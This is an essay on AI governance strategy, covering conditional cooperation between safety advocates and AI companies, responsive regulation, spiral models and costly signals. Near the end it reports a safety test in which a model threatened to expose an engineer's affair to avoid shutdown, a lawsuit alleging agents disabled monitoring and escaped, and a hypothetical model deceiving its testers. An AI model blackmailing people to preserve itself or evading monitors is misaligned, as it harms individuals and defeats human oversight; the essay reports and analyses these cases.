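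He then asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators with the same skills who worked beside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay would eventually apply for jobs there. If they earned similar salaries, the money would probably come from funders with a stake in the company. Karpf expects either a revolving door between the evaluators and the company or a team too inexperienced to keep up with the company's staff. He compares the arrangement to the one between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

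Karpf overstates his case when he treats Amodei's plan as self-regulation. By his own summary, the plan includes mandatory evaluation at all frontier companies, and Amodei has also asked Congress to let the government halt dangerous models. Karpf replies that Amodei favours only rules that give Anthropic an advantage by forcing its rivals to adopt what it already does. That may be true, but a rule that helps Anthropic can still make AI safer. Karpf's claim that the industry should not shape its own rules is stronger, because Anthropic circulated a draft law in Congress that would have made it very hard for the government to stop a company.

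Others have made the point about legitimacy without discussing Amodei. According to Financial Express, Coxon wrote that the gamble on superintelligence "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", meaning its internal chat. Bengio told the Security Council that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all". He wanted governments to license frontier AI as they license medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and to require liability insurance. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train and to release.

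Campaign groups have built this principle into their demands. PauseAI, a network of volunteers, wants to ban the development of only the most powerful general-purpose AI systems. Its *FAQ* says the ban should last until people know how to build provably safe AI and have it under democratic control. PauseAI's *AI not just coming for your job* adds that "the burden of proof belongs with the people doing the building". PauseAI US, a separate organisation that Holly Elmore founded, campaigns for a treaty to pause frontier AI until "representative oversight" exists, according to Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore*. ControlAI briefs lawmakers, most of whom it believes still know little about the danger. ControlAI (2026) reported that by March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers, along with more than 90 US congressional offices.

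The democratic argument is awkward because an elected government may also choose to race. After Coxon's resignation, President Trump said that a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the United States needed, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Someone who objects only to private executives making the decision would have no complaint if Trump made it instead. Bengio avoids this problem by arguing that no single country has the right to make it either, because the harm would cross borders. But his demand is much harder to meet because it requires an international agreement.

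### Safety work as cover

Safetywashing is the use of safety work or safety-minded partners to look responsible without reducing risk. The term comes from greenwashing, in which a polluter advertises its environmental projects. It was in use by the time of the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, where the British prime minister interviewed Elon Musk. AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) called the interview an alarm bell for safety engineers, given Musk's "abysmal safety track record" at Tesla and Twitter. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) makes a scholarly version of the argument, examining how companies use alignment techniques and evaluation frameworks, among other technologies, to influence the law.

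Remmelt Ellen, a critic of AI companies within the safety community, applied the argument to jobs. He complained to 80,000 Hours, the careers nonprofit, that it listed posts at OpenAI and Anthropic as handpicked ways to help with the world's most pressing problems, without warning applicants about the companies' record. He feared that the companies would publicise their alignment research to fend off stricter duties, such as documenting the copyrighted material in their training data. He thought even sincere researchers could help the companies do this, because their work would never catch up with that of the teams making models more powerful. Ellen would rather the companies employed no alignment researchers and openly admitted that they were racing ahead.

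A reader replied that even a researcher with a ceremonial role could keep watch on the company, influence colleagues over lunch and blow the whistle if something went badly wrong. Ellen agreed that a lot depended on whistleblowing, and asked when anyone would do it.

In September 2026 some of them did speak up. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks both confirmed parts of Coxon's account while still working on safety at Anthropic. Nolan reports that Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems. Safety staff can therefore damage a company's image as well as protect it, though Ellen could fairly reply that Anthropic kept building more capable models afterwards.

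*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay by an adviser to ControlAI, extends the charge to outside evaluators. It argues that testing a model helps only if a law stops the company from releasing a dangerous one. Without such a law, evaluators leave the public to prove that a model is dangerous, when the company should have to prove that it is safe. The companies also decide who gets access, when, and under what secrecy terms. The essay quotes METR's chief executive as saying that METR's early work did not provide meaningful oversight, partly because confidentiality agreements left it without formal permission to raise an alarm.

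Some readers pointed out that relevant laws exist, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. One argued that lawmakers could more easily require evaluations if competent evaluators were already at work. That seems right, since bank supervision also depends on people who know how banks operate. But the essay's first point has held up well, since no law stopped OpenAI from releasing Astra after testers said they could not determine whether it was safe.

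Benton left Anthropic for METR to hold AI companies accountable, but METR can see inside those companies only with their permission. The hope is that METR can change the companies' incentives by showing that independent checks are possible.

### Bengio's letter

On October 8, 2026, Bengio published an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He began by admitting that for years he had played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He called this motivated reasoning and wrote that he could not keep it up after ChatGPT came out.

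Bengio then told researchers at the frontier developers that he did not mean "to pass judgement on those who choose to continue". He acknowledged that they had real reasons to stay, above all that they could do good with far more information and resources than the public had. But he asked them to reflect honestly on whether they wanted to be part of an effort that might be pushing humanity towards catastrophe. He argued that the companies' safety efforts were not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

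Bengio was harder on the chief executives. Altman and Amodei had given speeches very similar to his at the same Security Council meeting, where Altman said that "we have a choice in front of us". Bengio replied that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had often spoken about the risk but had not done enough about it, and that they were not acting like leaders who believed they had a choice. He granted that shareholders, the profit motive and the race constrained them. But he rejected the two usual reasons for racing, that the United States must get to self-improving AI before China and that each American company must get there before the others because only it will behave morally. He wrote that no country or company was prepared to build such AI safely.

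Bengio compared the moment to 1946, when the United States offered to place atomic weapons under international control. The plan failed within a year because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would leave the arms race first.

The letter was also a recruitment appeal. Bengio wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to the work of his nonprofit, LawZero, but that it lacked time and people. In a November interview, CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*, he went a little further and said that people who work on safety at the companies are also "in some ways" contributing to the danger. He can hold this view and still refuse to judge them, because people can do harm for understandable reasons.

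### Whether leaving slows a company

Earlier resignations had much less effect than Coxon's. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Sharma's drew about 1 million in two days. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's post passed 100 million within days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Within days the leaders of rival companies agreed it was time to slow down, and Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

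It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. His argument was not new, and Lichtenberg credits the timing. Voters had turned against data centres, and 64 percent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing. Lichtenberg also warns of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. The Hugging Face break-in had already alarmed the industry. Altman had also said in July that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

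Coxon also had help from people who stayed. Lichtenberg lists Hubinger's public support first among the things that set Coxon's resignation apart from earlier ones. That support mattered so much because Hubinger still led alignment science at Anthropic. If everyone who prioritises safety took Bengio's advice, the next person to resign would have no one inside the company to confirm their account.

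The effect of a resignation also depends on who leaves. Coxon trained models, so his departure took a little labour out of the race. Bengio addressed his appeal to people who prioritise safety. If only they leave, a company keeps the staff who make its models more capable and loses those most likely to notice a problem. Nothing on record suggests that losing Coxon or Benton slowed Anthropic down. A large enough walkout by the people who train models might well force a company to stop, but nobody has tried one. For a single safety researcher, leaving makes most sense when they have useful work to go to, as Benton had at METR.

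### Whether a race justifies personal hostility

In its FAQ, PauseAI calls the race to the bottom "simply the result of market dynamics" and applauds OpenAI for taking the risk of extinction seriously. It protests outside the company anyway because, by its account, OpenAI's strategy is to reach superintelligence first without having solved alignment. The group commits itself to peaceful protest, and Transformer reported that PauseAI's statement on the attack on Altman's home condemned intimidation and harassment as well as violence.

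Elmore, whose PauseAI US has different leaders and a different approach, is far more personal in her opposition. When Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, announced that he was joining Anthropic, she replied "Sellout". He had written that companies like Anthropic were building technology with a significant chance of destroying humanity's entire future. The interviewer who tells this story in *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry* had felt some sympathy for Carlsmith but found Elmore's bluntness clarifying. In *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, Elmore told people who work for AI companies that she would not be friends with them, though they could still contact her to "spill dirt" or get help leaving.

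Hostility toward AI companies could have a purpose beyond expressing anger. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, Elmore argues that safety advocates keep quiet because they fear losing their standing with a glamorous industry. "It should hurt to work with AI companies," she writes. A former OpenAI employee replied that the companies had made it "cool to race forward", and that peer pressure affects even people who think they are immune. If so, hostility could make the companies less prestigious and add to the recruitment problem that Wiblin says they fear.

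But personal hostility is easily directed at the wrong people. One reader of Elmore's farewell post had given PauseAI $30,000, partly because of her earlier writing, and objected that she was now dismissing people like them. Accusations also need to be accurate. Elmore once told the press that OpenAI had broken its charter when it had changed its usage policy, a much less serious matter, and she spent hours correcting the mistake.

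Coxon's story counts against shunning people who work at AI companies. While he was at OpenAI, a friend tried to persuade him to give up pretraining because it might be dangerous for the world, but he stayed in the job. When he finally decided to quit, he asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice, and they helped spread his warning.

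## The case for making cooperation conditional

Outsiders can help an AI company while it keeps its safety promises, penalise it when it breaks them, and help it again once it puts things right. They then don't have to decide in advance whether its leaders are friends or enemies. The main theory behind this approach comes from research on how governments regulate businesses such as nursing homes and coal mines.

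When *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite 1992) set out the theory, most regulators believed in gentle persuasion, while most scholars of regulation thought companies obeyed only when threatened. Ayres and Braithwaite thought each side was partly right, because executives have mixed motives. Braithwaite had interviewed executives and gone with inspectors on their visits. He met nursing home managers who made costly improvements even where the authorities never prosecuted anyone, and others who cared only about profit. Often the same manager behaved well one month and badly the next.

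Persuasion alone fails because people who only want money will exploit it. Relying mostly on punishment fails too, because it insults managers who meant to comply, leads companies to share methods of legal resistance, and keeps inspectors in court when they could be inspecting. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls in the Second World War. Bowles thought 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would probably obey, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5 percent was credible.

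Ayres and Braithwaite recommended tit-for-tat, which means cooperating with a company first, punishing it when it cheats, and forgiving it when it stops. The political scientist John Scholz had already reached the same conclusion with a numerical model of companies that care only about costs. Ayres and Braithwaite were encouraged that the strategy also suited executives who wanted to do the right thing.

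### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite arranged a regulator's options in a pyramid. Persuasion is at the wide base because most cases should end there. The next steps up are a warning letter, civil fines, criminal prosecution, temporary suspension of a licence and, at the top, permanent loss of the licence.

Suppose a frontier developer promises a regulator full records of its models' misbehaviour and then withholds some. The regulator would first meet the company's staff, explain what was missing and help them find a secure way to share it. If that failed, it would send a letter with a deadline, then impose fines. If the company still refused, the regulator could seek prosecution, then suspend and finally revoke the company's permission to train new models. Whenever the company handed over the records, the regulator would return to friendly terms. Suspending or revoking permission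 would require a licensing system like the one Bengio has proposed, which the United States does not have.

The middle steps matter because a regulator with only one drastic power can rarely use it. Companies know that the government won't take a television station off the air over a minor offence. If a government's only power over OpenAI were to shut down ChatGPT, which has a billion monthly users, it would struggle to punish a late safety report.

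Fines can also be too small. A draft federal bill of June 2026 would have allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A year-long violation would cost at most $365 million, or about 0.04 percent of Anthropic's $900 billion valuation at the time.

Penalties should grow while a company stalls, because otherwise it can save money by negotiating instead of complying. Mikita Balesni saw something like this in his last week at OpenAI. In a post quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, he described outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them employee-like access. His account doesn't suggest that OpenAI faced any penalty for the delay.

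A second pyramid applies to a whole industry and starts with self-regulation. If that fails, the government makes companies write their own rules, which it then approves and enforces. The next two levels are detailed government rules, first with penalties at the regulator's discretion and then with automatic ones. The June 2026 bill was close to the second level, since it would have made each large developer publish a safety plan and hire licensed auditors to check that it complied.

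Ayres and Braithwaite expected regulators with severe powers to need to use them least, provided they kept the threat in the background. In a study of 96 Australian agencies, Braithwaite and a colleague had found a group of agencies that had enormous powers but almost never used them. The study could not show whether those agencies achieved more than others. In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite cites later research, including a 2016 review of studies on deterring corporate crime, as evidence that the approach works.

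The theory fits AI less well where the first offence could be a catastrophe. Tit-for-tat depends on the two sides meeting again, and Ayres and Braithwaite admitted that persuasion fails when a company that cares only about profit deals with a regulator just once. They also accepted that some offences are so profitable that no threat will deter them, so the regulator has to take away the company's ability to commit them. A government that feared disaster from a single training run would therefore need to require permission beforehand. It could still use persuasion for late reports or incomplete records.

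### Pressing and negotiating

Regulators and companies that deal with each other for years can learn to cooperate, but their closeness also makes capture more likely, where the regulator comes to serve the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed adding a public interest group as a safeguard. It would see everything the regulator saw, join the negotiations, and be able to sue the company if the regulator would not. Rival groups could replace it if the company won it over. Ayres and Braithwaite warned that this would fail if the group had legal rights but no real power or information.

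AI safety groups play some of these roles but lack the legal powers. PauseAI protests, ControlAI lobbies, and METR negotiates access to the companies. In principle, protest makes a company more willing to talk to METR, and an agreement with METR gives the company a way to answer its critics. Researchers have tested a similar idea in experiments on radical and moderate groups.

Conditional cooperation works only if the negotiators have something to offer, such as expertise, a credible public assessment or support for a bill. The company must also believe that a deal will reduce the pressure from campaigners, or that refusing one will increase it. If campaigners attack just as hard after a concession, the company has less reason to make another.

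The division of labour can extend inside a company. Braithwaite often saw coal mine safety directors take an inspector aside and point out a hazard that head office would not pay to fix, because they wanted the inspector to order the repair. Friendly inspectors learned more, but the tips were useful only because inspectors had the power to insist on repairs. Safety staff at an AI company could use outside pressure in the same way.

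### The preemption deal

In October 2025, safety advocates argued over whether to make a deal with the AI industry. The industry wanted preemption, a federal law that would stop states from making their own AI rules. Earlier that year, supporters of preemption had failed to win even 50 Senate votes for a moratorium on state AI laws.

Dean Ball, who had helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy, proposed a trade on October 2 in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. Developers that spent heavily on AI research would have to publish how they tested for severe risks and reduced them. Developers of widely used models would also have to publish how they intended those models to behave. Both duties would be permanent. In return, for three years, states could not pass laws aimed at AI developers on pricing algorithms, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. General laws,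 such as those on consumer protection and civil rights, would still apply.

A week later, the policy writer Anton Leicht endorsed the idea in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*. He argued that safety advocates and "accelerationists", who want fast AI development with few rules, were both about to lose influence. He expected politicians to focus on jobs and child safety as voters began to care about AI. Unions and child-safety groups had helped defeat the moratorium because it threatened everyone's preferred laws, but they had little reason to fight for rules on frontier models. Leicht also feared Leading the Future, a political fund with $100 million from the venture capital firm a16z and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, among others. It could threaten to spend against any member of Congress who talked to safety groups.

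Leicht wanted more from the deal than Ball did. California had already passed similar transparency rules, so he thought safety advocates should also get at least light testing of models before release, or some basic regulation of the companies themselves. He proposed that groups with few ties to the wider coalition start the talks in private. Groups with closer ties could voice "mild alibi reservations" in public while telling congressional offices that they would not fight the deal. This plan divides the labour, but it also relies partly on pretence. Ayres and Braithwaite, by contrast, wanted every member of the groups involved to have access to information about regulatory deals.

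In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht then asked both sides to stop attacking each other. Safety advocates should not try to drive out the "tech right", the circle of technology figures around Trump that includes David Sacks. In exchange, the tech right should stop treating safety advocates as its main enemy. Leicht admitted that safety advocates could not be expected to hold back while the tech right kept attacking them.

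Shakeel Hashim called the proposal "a terrible idea" in Transformer's *A deal not worth making*. He thought Leicht overestimated the industry's money, since there was little evidence that a similar fund for cryptocurrency had swung elections. He also doubted that a bill could get enough votes, since it would probably need 60 senators and each exception added to win over Democrats would lose Republicans. Above all, he argued, abandoning the coalition would give safety advocates a reputation for betraying their partners. If Leicht was right that other issues would soon draw attention away from frontier safety, advocates would need those partners even more.

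Hashim proposed a narrower bargain, with a federal law on frontier safety in exchange for preempting state laws on those same issues only. That would leave the other groups' laws in place, so safety advocates would be conceding only state laws on their own issues. They could promise to drop their own opposition to Leicht's broader deal, but they could not secure the agreement of the child-safety groups or the votes of 60 senators. Ball, who then worked at a think tank, could not bind the companies either.

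In December 2025, Republican leaders gave up on adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, according to MLex's *US AI policy group celebrates state AI law preemption dropping from NDAA* (2025). Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits a coalition that ran from Steve Bannon to Bernie Sanders for the defeat. Trump then signed an order to withhold some federal broadband money from states with AI laws that his administration considered onerous. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override such laws, according to the Associated Press's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

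In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill similar to the bargain. It would have blocked state laws on how companies develop AI for three years and required independent audits of the largest developers every six months. The audit requirement was much stronger than the duties Ball had proposed, but it would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

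In Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Hashim called the bill the best yet on AI safety, and Leicht argued that it was worth the trade. Several safety groups opposed it, including Americans for Responsible Innovation. LawAI, a legal research group, also called it the best attempt so far in a commentary, but wanted narrower preemption before it passed. Hashim wrote that safety advocates would not decide the outcome, because House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections.

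Axios reported that the White House was meanwhile negotiating a different trade with Senator Marsha Blackburn, offering laws on child safety and deepfakes in return for preemption. This fits Leicht's prediction that child safety would push frontier safety aside. But he had also seen no obvious way for frontier safety to become a major public issue, and the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation made it one within months.

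In November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had heavily influenced their vote. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) could not yet tell what kind of AI policy would follow. Fourteen months after Ball's proposal, safety advocates had kept their allies and gained public support but still had no federal law on frontier safety.

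Ball had joined OpenAI by then. He went to lead a team working on its frontier policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). His move could help safety advocates, since he knows what they want from a deal. It also shows why Hashim worried that a private bargain would make advocates look too close to the industry.

### Who can escalate, and who can stop

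Critics of conditional engagement can object that safety groups, unlike regulators, cannot fine a company or take away its licence, and that companies can retaliate. Transformer reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had subpoenaed more of its nonprofit critics than people had realised, in an unsuccessful search for links to Elon Musk.

Weak regulators have sometimes managed with little more than a threat to a company's reputation. Ayres and Braithwaite describe British water pollution inspectors who stressed the humiliation of a court appearance because they could expect only tiny fines from the courts. Braithwaite had earlier found that executives cared deeply about bad publicity even when it did little damage to profits. But a company with good lawyers can recognize when a regulator is unable to carry out its threat, and refuse to comply.

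Braithwaite later proposed "networked escalation" for poor countries whose governments struggle to confront powerful corporations. A weak regulator brings in other organisations as it moves up the pyramid. An AI evaluator whose private complaint to a company failed could similarly take it to journalists, then employees, then a state attorney general. Involving others makes the evaluator's threat more credible, but it cannot call off the attorney general if the company gives in.

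Another objection is that nobody coordinates the steps. A loose movement cannot promise to end a penalty the way a government agency can. If OpenAI gave evaluators everything they asked for, PauseAI would still protest, because it wants a ban. Defenders can reply that each group only has to keep its own word. It can publish its demands, say what it will do if the company refuses, and give credit when the company agrees.

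Mowshowitz did part of this in November 2026, when OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. He welcomed the agreements because OpenAI had made them voluntarily. He also said plainly that they fell short of Altman's September pledge, because the assessors would work for only a few months, could not read the company's Slack and could speak only to certain staff. His judgement of OpenAI's conduct was fair, but he named no penalty if the company failed to go further.

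Companies may also treat any penalty as proof that their critics never meant to cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite imagined an honest taxpayer who misreads a rule, is treated as a cheat by an auditor, and stops trying to follow the law and tries to beat the auditor instead. Valerie Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, recommended explaining the complaint fully, listening to objections, and raising penalties only when the other side makes no genuine effort. A company is also less likely to see a penalty as a sign of bad faith if it has known about it for months.

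Being polite to opponents helps only if their hostility depends on how they are treated. Leicht suspected that Sacks attacked safety advocates partly because they had no allies among Republican politicians, which made them a safe target. If so, being more polite to Sacks would have achieved little, and winning over a few Republican senators might have achieved more.

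## When distrust makes the other side less cooperative

Andrew Critch expected AI companies to disclose less if critics attacked them, while Rob Wiblin expects public criticism to make them behave better. Both could be right about different leaders. One chief executive may want to be open about a model's failures but fear that critics will use the information against the company. Reassurance could persuade that executive to disclose more, but it would not sway one who keeps quiet because secrecy is profitable.

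Political scientists have studied the same problem between rival states, where a wrong guess about the other side's motives can lead to war.

### Spirals and failed appeasement

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis compared two ways states misjudge each other. An MIT OpenCourseWare handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, summarises them as opposites.

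In the spiral model, one state punishes another and expects better behaviour. The punishment frightens or angers the other state, which becomes more aggressive. The first state decides that its punishment was too mild and punishes harder. Two states with only minor differences can end up at war this way, so conciliation is the better policy under this model. In the deterrence model, a state makes a concession and expects better behaviour, but the other state concludes that threats work and demands more. When the conceding state finally stands firm, the other state doesn't believe it and may go far enough to start a war. Under this model, the better policy is to be firm from the beginning.

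Critics may attack an AI company for publishing a candid safety report. If the company then publishes less, they may take that as a sign of guilt and attack again. On the other hand, if a respected safety group praises a company despite a broken promise, the company may learn that it can break promises without consequences.

People caught in a spiral often don't notice their own part in it. They think circumstances forced them to be harsh, and they assume the other side knows this, so its anger looks like malice. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives an example from the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that the treaty was aimed only at armed aggression, and that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the Biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." By that reasoning, a Soviet objection could only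 be proof of guilt. People make the same mistake when they say that an honest AI company has nothing to fear from its critics.

Misplaced trust can do more harm than misplaced distrust. Jervis argues that British leaders in the 1930s believed Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their views about what had caused the First World War. Their policy would have suited a Germany that wanted only security, but it helped to destroy Europe.

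The handout lists conditions that make conciliation riskier, and two of them fit AI companies well. Strong states are more likely to think that a concession was a response to their threats, and some concessions make the other side stronger still. A frontier developer that gains respected endorsements, skilled safety staff and a weak law can refuse demands it would once have accepted. But the handout suggests that conciliation may be safer with an aggressor that doesn't know it is one. An executive who sincerely believes that only their company can build superintelligence safely may be in that position, and would probably see a penalty as an injustice.

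Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, objected that Jervis's models leave out states that are both greedy and insecure. Many AI companies plausibly have both motives, since they want to win the market and fear rivals and lawsuits. Glaser also argued that pressure on a state can work by changing who holds power inside it, even if no leader learns anything. Similarly, an outcry over a company's candid report could help the lawyer who had advised against publishing it, while an outcry over secrecy could help the researcher who had wanted to publish.

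### The assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma

Jervis explained the difference between fear and greed with two games. One is Rousseau's stag hunt, in which a group of men will all eat well if they all stay at their posts and trap the stag. If one man leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a smaller meal and the others get nothing. Each man most wants the group to catch the stag. His second choice is to chase a rabbit while the others wait, his third is for everyone to chase rabbits, and his last is to wait for the stag alone.

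This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate, but only if it expects the other to do so. Cooperation can fail even though everyone wants it. A hunter may suspect that a companion lacks self-control, or that the companion distrusts somebody else in the group. If he voices this suspicion, the others expect him to leave, which gives them more reason to leave themselves.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated than if both defected. Each player's first choice is to cheat a partner who cooperates, and mutual cooperation comes second, the reverse of their order in a stag hunt. Trust can't solve this if the game is played only once, because a player who is certain the other will cooperate still does better by cheating. If the players expect to keep meeting indefinitely, the fear of losing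 future cooperation can make the game more like a stag hunt.

Jervis thought that fear of being exploited was the main cause of conflict between states that would rather cooperate. Such states can lower the risk by inspecting each other, or by splitting a large deal into many small ones so that neither loses much if the other cheats. Evaluators embedded in an AI company could lower the same risk for outsiders by showing them, before much depends on it, whether the company's leaders are keeping their word.

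### Signals that cost something

Two sides that want to cooperate still have to learn this about each other, and a liar can make the same friendly speech as an honest person. Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, looked for actions that a liar would be unwilling to copy. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) found that such actions can build trust if trustworthy players will take bigger risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. Kydd later gave the example of Mikhail Gorbachev, whose often unilateral steps to withdraw from Europe persuaded even suspicious observers because a Soviet leader bent on expansion would not have taken them.

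*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes Kydd's model as a game with two rounds. A benign player has the preferences of the stag hunt, and a hostile player has those of the prisoner's dilemma. Neither player knows which kind the other is. Both kinds lose equally if they cooperate and the other side cheats, but only the hostile player also gives up a gain by not cheating. So there is always a level of stakes in the first round at which a benign player will cooperate and a hostile one will not. If the stakes are too low, a hostile player cooperates too, in order to cheat in the bigger second round. If they are too high, even a benign player doesn't dare to cooperate.

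Kydd concluded that players who want only security can always reassure each other, however little they trust each other at first. Yoder and Haynes tested this on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates. They randomly gave each player benign or hostile payoffs, and told the players that the chance of facing a benign partner was a third, a half or two thirds. They also varied the stakes of the opening round, from a fifth to double those of the final round.

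The signals worked, though less well than Kydd's model predicted. Pairs of benign players cooperated most in the final round when the opening stakes were moderate. At the lowest stakes, less than 60 percent of the cooperative moves came from benign players, compared with nearly 85 percent at the highest. But when players started with little trust, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time even at moderate stakes. The players were students playing for small sums, so the results are weak evidence about how chief executives would behave. However, Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions that favoured cooperation, so real opponents with a bitter history may find it even harder to reassure each other.

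CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI in an October 2023 policy brief. It defined a costly signal as a statement or action whose sender will suffer if it fails to follow through. A company that publicly commits to testing its models can damage its reputation by breaking its word. It pays for test facilities up front and for long-term verification over time. Work on more interpretable models also costs money at first, but the company may earn some of it back.

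By this standard, the chief executives' speeches in favour of slowing down were weak signals, since a leader who meant to keep racing could have given them too. OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay were better evidence, because both companies gave up time in a close race. OpenAI risked less by signing limited agreements with outside assessors, since a leader who planned to hide the most important records could have signed them too. Permanent access to everything would reveal far more about a leader's intentions, but it might deter a leader who meant well.

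### How AI companies differ from states

Jervis and Kydd wrote about states, which have no authority above them to enforce their promises. AI companies answer to governments that can enforce a contract, punish a false report or use the enforcement pyramid described by Ayres and Braithwaite. Outsiders therefore have less need to guess a leader's motives correctly, as long as a government is willing to act.

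The two sides are also less equal than rival states, because OpenAI can end METR's access but METR cannot threaten OpenAI's survival. Jervis warned that if one side seems to have no choice but to cooperate, the other can threaten to stop cooperating unless it gets more. An evaluator who badly needs access is vulnerable to this threat.

An AI company usually worries more about its rivals than about outside critics, and kinder critics would not make those rivals slow down. A spiral of distrust between companies may need a different solution, such as an agreement among them. Companies also withhold information for reasons that have little to do with hostility or ambition, including protecting trade secrets and their customers' privacy.

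### A worked example

Suppose a company finds that its new model deceives the people who test it. Its leader can share the finding or withhold it. Outsiders then either engage constructively, with probability p, or attack. The table gives illustrative values of each outcome for two imaginary leaders, one wary and one opportunistic.

| Leader's choice | Outsiders engage constructively | Outsiders attack |
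|---|---|---|
| Share (either leader) | 4 | 0 |
| Guard (wary leader) | 3 | 2 |
| Guard (opportunistic leader) | 5 | 2 |

The wary leader does best by sharing with constructive outsiders, who may help to fix the problem, and worst by sharing with attackers. If the leader puts the chance of constructive engagement at p, sharing is worth 4p on average and guarding is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Sharing is therefore better only if p exceeds 2/3. A wary leader who sees a 60 percent chance of constructive engagement stays silent, because sharing is worth 2.4 and guarding 2.6. At 80 percent, the leader shares, because sharing is worth 3.2 and guarding 2.8. Outsiders can persuade this leader to share just by being more reliably constructive.

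The opportunistic leader gets 5 for guarding against constructive outsiders, perhaps because secrecy brings an earlier release while the outsiders' goodwill makes the company look responsible. Guarding is now worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Sharing would be worth more only if p were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even if outsiders are certain to be friendly, guarding is worth 5 and sharing 4. Their friendliness alone therefore makes this leader better off without changing what the leader does.

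Suppose that outsiders never attack a leader who shares, and impose a penalty, f, on one who guards. The penalty might be a fine or the loss of a respected partner. Sharing is worth 4 to either leader. Guarding is worth at most 5 − f to the opportunistic leader, so any penalty above 1 makes sharing the better choice. The wary leader would share anyway. Outsiders can therefore use this policy without knowing which leader they face. Similarly, Glaser noted that a state can sometimes use the same policy toward an adversary that is both greedy and insecure as toward one whose motives are unknown.

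If outsiders attack whatever the leader does, sharing is worth 0 and guarding is worth 2, so both leaders guard. Harsher attacks don't help if they do equal damage whether the leader shares or guards. For example, taking 10 points from every outcome would still leave guarding ahead by 2.

Many real cases fall between these extremes. If outsiders attack half the time whatever a leader does, and also penalise guarding, the penalty must exceed 1.5 to get the opportunistic leader to share. Attacking leaders who share therefore makes it harder to deter guarding.

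### Attacks on disclosure

The outcry that made OpenAI stop silencing departing employees in 2024 penalized the company almost entirely for guarding information. A year later, Anthropic faced a backlash over something it had chosen to publish.

In May 2025 Anthropic released a 120-page safety report on its Claude Opus 4 model. In one test, the company placed the model in a fictional firm, where it read emails showing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the engineer shut it down. In *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, Goldman (2025) reported that some critics on social media said the results made users distrust both the model and Anthropic. Goldman feared that other companies would respond by disclosing less.

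A lawsuit can have the same effect. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta also cited two of OpenAI's own publications. In one, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had been able to disable monitoring inside the company, and in the other, it reported finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI replied that it had been transparent since the break-in and that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI company had identified.

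Other companies might conclude that they should publish less. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* mainly concerns OpenAI's conduct. It alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and that for weeks it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. A state can't overlook such conduct just because a company has admitted to some of it. It could, however, seek a smaller penalty when a company reports its own failure than when someone else discovers it, so that companies would still benefit from being honest.

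### What the example leaves out

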